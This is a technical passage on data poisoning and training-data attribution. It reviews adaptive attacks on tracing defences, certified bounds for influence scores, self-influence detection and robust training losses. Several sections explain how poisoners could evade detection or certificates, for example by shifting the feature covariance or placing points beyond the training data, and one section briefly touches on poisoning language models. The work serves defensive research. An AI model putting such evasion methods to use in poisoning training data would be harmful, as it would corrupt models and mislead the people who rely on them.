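Most results so far come from attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. The three attacks used to test Δ-Influence predate it, and RepT was tested on a standard backdoor. An older result shows how much adapting the attack can matter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied filters that delete anomalous examples before training. The filters defeated every existing attack tested in the paper.

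Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to defeat the filters, which had looked reliable until then. With the filters in use, adding only 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attackers knew the clean training data and the test set. The classifiers were linear, and the filters measured properties such as distance from other examples, so the figures do not carry over to influence scores.

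Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS against an attacker who knew about it. They chose the single-target image attack because GAS had performed worst on it. The AUPRC for finding the poison fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and for finding the target from 0.86 to 0.78. The target's average position on the list of suspects went from 1.16 to 1.28, so it was still usually first. In a simpler test on the image backdoor, the AUPRC for finding the poison fell by 7%, to 0.93.

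These losses are small, but they are a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. The stronger test needed so much memory that Hammoudeh and Lowd had to use 40 poisoned images instead of 50, and fewer models to prepare them. This reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to about 64%. An attacker with more computing power might avoid some of that drop. The test also covered only one attack on a small image classifier.

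TraceGuard's results against informed attackers were mixed. For two of the three attacks tested, it still removed all the poison under some forms of adaptation. In one case, adaptation cut the share of poison removed to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate before filtering from 87.4% to 8.1%. In another, the share removed fell to 12.7%, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering, compared with 1.6% without adaptation. Concealment can therefore weaken an attack greatly, but not always enough to make it fail.

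Influence estimates can help the attacker as well as the investigator. One of Koh and colleagues' three attacks used influence functions to design the poison, as did Koh and Liang's earlier attack on the dog-and-fish classifier. Luo and colleagues' rewriting experiments suggest the same for language models. An investigator should therefore assume that poisoners also have the best published attribution method.

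### Finding the poison and stopping the attack

An attack can succeed even when a tracing system detects most of the poison. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, Li, Xiao and colleagues deleted only the poison that TraceGuard had found, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Deleting all the poison lowered the rate to 1.6%, so the few examples that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

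The opposite happened with Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10. Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. Removing the other 80.6% of the poison instead left the success rate at 100%. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that a few of the images caused nearly all of the attack's effect. The comparison is not quite fair, because the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, and deleting those may have helped change the prediction. A better control would remove the same number of clean images together with the undetected poison. Either way, the share of poison found was a poor predictor of whether removal would stop the attack, so a test of tracing should also retrain the model and repeat the attack.

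The fraction of poisoned examples in a test also affects how precise a detector appears. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Poison can therefore be a much smaller fraction of a large training set than of the datasets typically used to test detectors. Suppose a detector catches 99% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If 250 of 5,000 examples are poisoned, as in the backdoor test of RepT, about 84% of the flagged examples are poison. If 250 of a million are poisoned, the same detector flags about 10,000 clean examples, and only about 2.4% of the flagged examples are poison.

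Low poisoning rates can also make detection harder. In tests by Li, Xiao and colleagues, TraceGuard missed the poison from one attack at all four poisoning rates below 5%. It also deleted 5–10% of the data in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% of a poison-free mixture. An investigator who does not already know that an attack took place therefore cannot treat flagged data as proof of one.

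Testing against fixed attacks is still worthwhile. It rules out defences that fail, and a defence that passes would probably stop someone who copies a published attack unchanged. Adaptive tests are more demanding, but they too cover only the attacks that the researchers thought of and had the resources to run.

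## Provable limits on how far the scores can move

Unlike an adaptive test, a certificate covers every change in a stated class, including attacks nobody has thought of. It might guarantee that an influence score stays between 0.2 and 0.4 however an adversary alters ten training examples, or that one example stays ranked above another.

Predictions are easier to certify. Suppose a developer divides the training data into 11 groups, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Altering one example can change only one classifier. If nine classifiers classify an email as genuine and two as spam, an attacker who alters three examples can at worst reduce the vote to 6–5, so the result is still "genuine". The proof depends only on the vote count, so it works for any kind of classifier.

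Influence scores vary continuously with the data, and adjacent scores in a ranking can be very close, so a certificate for them cannot rely on counting votes. It has to bound how much gradients and curvature can change.

### Turning a distance between datasets into an interval

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) derives such limits using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement per example needed to turn one dataset into another. When one of the five people in the averaging example changed a 4 to −1, a fifth of the data moved by 5, so the dataset moved by 1. Moving all five numbers by 1 in the same direction would change the dataset by the same amount.

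The method starts with the rate at which a score changes as a small share of the training weight moves to a point z. This rate is the sensitivity kernel, S(z). If H is the Hessian averaged over the training examples, and the subscripts i, q and z mark the gradients and Hessians of the training example, the test example and the new point, then

S(z) = uᵀ(H_z − H)v + wᵀH_q v + uᵀH_i w,

where u = H⁻¹g_q, v = H⁻¹g_i and w = H⁻¹g_z.

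The first term, the Hessian term, captures the curvature that z adds. The other two are gradient terms. Extra weight at z shifts the parameters in proportion to w, which changes the gradients of the test example and the training example.

Moving a small weight from z to z′ changes the score by that weight times S(z′) − S(z). If L is the steepest slope of the kernel, known as its Lipschitz constant, the change is at most L times the weight times the distance moved. Adding up all the movements gives an interval for every dataset within a distance ε of the original:

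score ± ε · L, plus an error that should shrink like ε².

In the averaging example, the kernel for a number's score on the average is 4 − z, whose slope has magnitude 1. Li and colleagues use an averaged Hessian and the opposite sign, so their interval, converted to the units used here, is the score ± ε/5. With ε = 1, no score should move by more than 0.2. The lie lowered the average from 4 to 3, and the scores of the four honest numbers each fell by exactly 0.2.

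The liar's own score rose from 0 to 0.8, far outside its interval of −0.2 to 0.2. The interval applies only when the scored example stays the same while the rest of the data change, so it limits how much a provider can move other people's scores, but not how much a provider can gain by altering its own examples.

Li and colleagues certify the order of two scores by checking that their intervals do not overlap. This test can be too strict. For example, the score intervals for the numbers 1 and 2 are 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6, which overlap, but changing the other numbers moves both scores equally, so their order cannot change. Bounding the difference between two scores directly would certify more pairs.

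### A missing term

The kernel is complete for squared error but not for logistic regression, where z also changes the Hessians of all the other examples by shifting the parameters. The derivation leaves out this effect, which depends on the third derivative of the loss.

For example, a dataset has 1,000 training examples with the same input, x = 1, and 100 of them have the label 1. A logistic regression with one parameter gives label 1 a probability of 0.1. A training example with label 1 has an influence score of 0.009 on the loss for a test example with label 1. An attacker then changes ten labels from 0 to 1, which lowers the true score to 0.0081. If the two labels are a distance 1 apart, the dataset has moved by 0.01, and the kernel gives an interval of 0.0088 to 0.0092, which misses the new score. Including the missing term would widen the interval to between 0.008 and 0.010, which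 contains the new score.

Li and colleagues also present a theorem that the interval contains the leave-one-out influence once ε is at least the diameter of the data divided by n. Their argument applies to the influence formula recalculated without the example, which can give a value far from the effect of retraining when leverage is high.

### Why the intervals become useless for neural networks

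A small change to the data can send a neural network's training to a different minimum, which a derivative at the old minimum cannot predict. Li and colleagues therefore switch to TRAK, which keeps the trained parameters fixed. They write the score as

φ_qᵀQ⁻¹φ_i,

where φ is a vector of gradient features for each example. Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training data, plus a small damping constant on the diagonal. They call it the feature covariance.

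Multiplying by Q⁻¹ magnifies differences in directions where the features vary little. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the test example lies one standard deviation from zero in both. Moving a training example's features by 0.01 changes its score by 0.01 if the move is in the first direction and by 1 if it is in the second. Li and colleagues call this spectral amplification. An interval based on ordinary Euclidean distance must allow for the worst direction, so it is extremely wide.

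On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the largest eigenvalue of Q was 271,000 times the smallest, and the reported amplification was 10,000 times. That second figure depends on the damping constant as well as the network. Amplification here is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue, and the damping constant of 0.0001 keeps every eigenvalue at or above 0.0001. The amplification therefore cannot exceed 10,000, although the paper's abstract puts it above that.

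### Measuring distance by the model's own features

Their solution is to measure distance in the same way that TRAK weighs features:

d(z, z′) = √[(φ(z) − φ(z′))ᵀ Q⁻¹ (φ(z) − φ(z′))].

Under this "natural" distance, the two moves in the last example have lengths of 0.01 and 1, which match the changes in the score. Natural W-TRAK, which uses this distance, no longer has to allow for short moves in low-variance directions that change the score a lot.

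The Lipschitz constant then depends on self-influence, φᵀQ⁻¹φ, which is an example's squared natural distance from zero. If a is the square root of an example's self-influence and R is the largest a in the training set, Li and colleagues prove that

L ≤ 2 · a_q · a_i · R.

They describe self-influence as equal to the Lipschitz constant, but the proof gives only this upper bound, which also depends on the test example and on R.

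The experiment used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its final layer (5,130 parameters) fine-tuned on 50,000 images.

| Distance | Lipschitz constant | Ranking pairs certified |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 77.1 million | 0% |
| Natural | 1.01 million | 68.7% |

The natural distance reduced the constant by a factor of 76, and the authors believe these are the first useful certified bounds for attribution in neural networks. However, only a linear classifier on fixed features was trained, so the experiment does not show what happens when the whole network is trained.

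The two constants are also in different units. Multiplying every feature by ten and adjusting the damping to match would leave the TRAK scores and the natural constant unchanged, but the Euclidean constant would fall tenfold. The same value of ε therefore allows different changes under the two distances. In a smaller run with 5,000 images, the reduction was 3,015-fold, while the theoretical prediction was roughly 430-fold. In the larger run, the reduction was 76-fold, while the prediction was roughly 520-fold.

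### How small the certified changes are

Li and colleagues plot the share of certified pairs against ε, but their text does not give the ε for the 68.7% figure. Their formulas show that it must be small. No TRAK score can be larger in magnitude than a_q · a_i, so the scores of two training examples i and j can differ by at most a_q(a_i + a_j). The half-widths of their intervals add up to 2εR · a_q(a_i + a_j). The intervals can therefore be separate only if

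ε < 1/(2R).

The algorithm caps the test example's self-influence at twice the largest value in the training set, so L can be at most 2√2 · R³. A constant of 1.01 million then means that R is at least 70, and ε must be below about 0.007. (The limit on ε could be higher for test images so unusual that the cap applies to them.)

A data provider with 1% of the images holds 500 of them. To stay within this limit, it could move them by an average natural distance of about 0.7, which is 1% of the distance from zero to the most extreme training image. Natural distance is also hard to relate to a rule about visible changes, because a change too small for a person to notice can greatly alter an image's gradient.

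### What a poisoner could do outside the certificate

The intervals hold only to first order. The formula does not bound the remaining error, so it guarantees nothing for a particular attack of finite size.

Both versions of the method also estimate the steepest slope from the training data. The version for convex models uses the largest slope between pairs of training examples. If the kernel were z² and the training points were 0, 1 and 2, that slope would be 3, but if a poisoner moved an example from 2 to 10, the slope between those two points would be 12. The TRAK version takes R from the training examples. The slope of its kernel can grow in proportion to the distance from zero, so a new point farther than R from zero can have a larger effect than the formula allows.

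The poisoner can also change the covariance that defines the distance. Suppose 100 training examples and the test example each have a single feature equal to 1. Without damping, Q is 1 and every TRAK score is 1. If the attacker changes one training example's feature to 100, Q rises to about 101 and the honest examples' scores fall to about 0.01. The attacker moved the dataset by 0.99 under the original covariance, but by only 0.098 under the poisoned one. A developer who calculated the interval at the smaller radius would get a range from −0.01 to 0.03, which excludes the honest-data score of 1. Calculating distances using the covariance of a small trusted dataset would stop the attacker from shrinking them, but the scores would still use the poisoned Q.

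An adversary could also exploit the assumption that the parameters stay fixed. Retraining on poisoned data changes the parameters, and therefore the features of every example, including the honest ones. The certificate covers only the change in the training weights that enter Q.

Even a stable TRAK ranking may be wrong. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared TRAK's errors with the true effect of removing an example, assuming random, unpoisoned data and more examples than parameters. The error from linearising the model could be as large as that effect, so TRAK did not preserve exact rankings, but it still separated very influential examples from weakly influential ones.

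If the true parameters have length B, the largest effects are about B times the size of the effects on unrelated test examples. Random projection can narrow that gap. According to Tong and colleagues, projecting d gradient dimensions down to k shrinks scores by a factor of about k/d when the test example is the training example itself, and √(k/d) when the two are unrelated. Keeping 1% of the dimensions therefore makes the gap about ten times smaller. A certificate for the projected scores would not correct the error introduced by projection.

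Li and colleagues acknowledge that computing gradient features for very large models takes a lot of computation, and that their method still needs to be extended to shifts in the test data and to other attribution methods. They answer the objection about different minima by choosing TRAK, but as a result their guarantees don't cover the effects of retraining. Test examples unlike the training data can have enormous self-influence, which they cap. They call this cap conservative, but it makes the intervals narrower than the theorem requires. They do not discuss an adversary who chooses points outside the training data or alters Q.

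### Self-influence as a detector

Li and colleagues argue that examples with high self-influence have unstable scores and are likely to be anomalous. To test this, they gave 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence. A randomly chosen mislabelled image ranked above a correctly labelled one 97% of the time (an AUROC of 0.970). The top 20% of the ranking contained 94.1% of the mislabelled images, so about 47% of those 10,000 images had wrong labels.

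The choice of gradients in φ determines what the detector can find. The main text uses gradients of the network's output, while the appendix uses gradients of the loss. With loss gradients, an image the model fits badly gets a high self-influence, which would explain why wrong labels stand out. Ranking the images by their loss might work nearly as well, but Li and colleagues do not report that comparison. A perfectly fitted poison has a loss gradient of zero, so the loss-gradient detector would miss it however high its leverage.

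With output gradients, self-influence is much closer to leverage, and the same poison could stand out. But in a linear model leverage does not depend on the label, so it would be poor at finding wrong labels. The AUROC of 0.970 is therefore weak evidence that self-influence would find high-leverage poison. The experiment's wrong labels were also not designed to evade detection.

### Limiting influence during training

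A developer can instead train the model so that no single example can change it much. Frank Hampel, who introduced the influence function in the 1970s, used it to judge how robust an estimator was, not to rank examples. It measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of contamination at a point z. *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) explains that if the influence function is bounded, a small amount of contamination can cause only limited bias, to a first approximation. Its largest magnitude over all z is called the gross-error sensitivity. This is infinite for an ordinary average, because an adversary can place z as far from the other data as they like.

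In the averaging example, limiting each number's pull to 3 changes the estimate from 4 to 3.25. Raising the 10 to a million would then have no effect. But a provider can still gain by lying. If payments are proportional to the size of each score, the person who supplied the 4 earns 10% of the money. Reporting −10 instead brings their pull up to the limit, which raises their share to 37.5% and moves them from fourth place to joint first. Bounded influence does make the lie less profitable, since it would earn 49% without the limit.

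*rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) applies this idea to neural classifiers by replacing the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives an example's label a probability of p, the part of the gradient that depends on the label is p^B times what it would be under cross-entropy, apart from a constant factor. The exponent B depends on two settings, β and λ. With β = 0.1 and λ = −0.5, which are among the values the paper recommends, B is 0.55, so an example whose label has a probability of 1% keeps about 8% of its weight.

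The rSDNet experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10% to 50% of the training labels replaced at random. Cross-entropy became much less accurate as the noise increased, while rSDNet remained fairly accurate on all three datasets with suitable settings. On clean data, rSDNet was only slightly less accurate than cross-entropy, and on CIFAR-10 its best setting reached 67.3%, compared with 67.8%.

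This would weaken the Outlier Attack. With the rSDNet settings above, altering the example in the earlier logistic regression would make its gradient about 20 times as long, instead of 45 times. The provider would still gain, and the new loss has no error to reduce in a poisoned example that the model fits perfectly.

Jana and Ghosh also show that their loss alone does not guarantee bounded influence when someone contaminates the inputs. In general, the network's gradients must stay bounded too. In their example, the gradients stayed bounded for a network with tanh units, which level off for large inputs, but not for one with ReLU units, which keep growing. They tested only fairly simple networks and left larger architectures to future work.

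Limiting how far the scores themselves can move requires a stronger condition, which statisticians call second-order robustness. Both the gradient and the Hessian must stay bounded for every example an attacker could submit, which also bounds the sensitivity kernel. To first order, replacing m of n examples then changes an untouched example's score by at most m/n times the kernel's range, however extreme the replacements are.

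Wang and colleagues' stability theorem limits how far the scores can move, though the limit is loose for neural networks. The limit does not depend on a distance between datasets, which an attacker could otherwise shrink.

### Certified predictions and uncertified rankings

Finding the smallest attack that could change even one prediction can be hard. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only flip training labels and knows that the victim will train a linear classifier. It defines a dataset's robustness for a test point as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the attacker's chosen label. It proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work in every case.

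Their tool finds bounds instead. For the lower bound, it splits the dataset into parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the results. This works because any solution for the whole dataset also solves every part. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, trains a classifier and counts the original training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The table shows average bounds for four of the 15 datasets.

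| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0 or 4) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Emotion in text (BERT features) | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

On 11 of the datasets, the average lower bound was less than one flip. The bounds differed widely between test points. For census income, the median lower bound was zero, but 5% of the test points had lower bounds above 500.

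These bounds do not certify what a particular training procedure will do. Suppose ten training examples have the same input, six with a positive label and four with a negative one. A classifier can fit every label only if they all agree, which takes at least four flips. But if the victim's classifier minimises errors, flipping two positive labels is enough to make it predict negative.

The upper bound can also fail in practice, because training may not find a classifier that gives the attacker's answer, even if one exists. When Gupta and colleagues retrained on the altered digit data, the attack succeeded on average 17% of the time. A rival method that uses influence functions to choose which labels to flip succeeded 4% of the time. That method found a set of flips for only 8% of the test points, so a failed influence-based search is poor evidence that a prediction is safe.

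Even a perfect certificate for predictions would not protect the scores. The perfectly fitted, high-leverage poison reversed a ranking without changing any prediction. In the voting scheme, an attacker who alters one example can change the scores of the others in its group without changing the majority vote. Each training example belongs to only one group, so no other classifier can give a second estimate of its score.

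Splitting the data into groups limits the damage. If the developer calculates each example's score from its own group's classifier and fixes the random seeds in advance, altering ten examples can change scores in at most ten groups. But the altered examples can still outrank unaltered ones and take their places among the examples that earn payment.
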